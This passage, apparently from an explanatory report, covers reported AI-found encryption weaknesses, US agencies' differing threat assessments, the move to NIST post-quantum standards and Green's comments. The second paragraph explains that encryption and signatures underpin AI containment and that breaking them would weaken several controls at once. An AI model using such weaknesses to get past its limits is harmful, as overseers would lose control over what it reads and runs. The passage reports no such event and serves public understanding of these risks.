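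The statement describes the findings as no immediate threat to the public. US officials were less consistent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December three federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The two positions may be compatible, since a weakness can matter a great deal to a few sensitive systems before it matters to everyone. Both companies have moved up their own switch to newer encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, so they evidently don't regard the problem as purely theoretical.

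These weaknesses matter for containment because developers use encryption, passwords and digital signatures to control what an AI system can read and which commands a computer will accept. A system that could solve the underlying problem would weaken several of these controls at once, much as the fire at Browns Ferry damaged all five cooling systems. Nothing in the statement suggests that an AI system used these weaknesses to get past any limits.

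The internet can move to the post-quantum standards published by the US standards agency NIST, which rely on different mathematics and aren't affected by the findings. Cryptographers developed those standards because they were worried about quantum computers long before one could break anything important. They weren't preparing for AI, so it is partly luck that the standards avoid these weaknesses.

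Green argued in July that this was a very good time for AI to become skilled at breaking codes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Organisations are already changing their encryption, and AI can test the new methods before everyone depends on them. Green made an exception for AI undermining "all of our hard problems altogether", because that would leave no safe method to change to.
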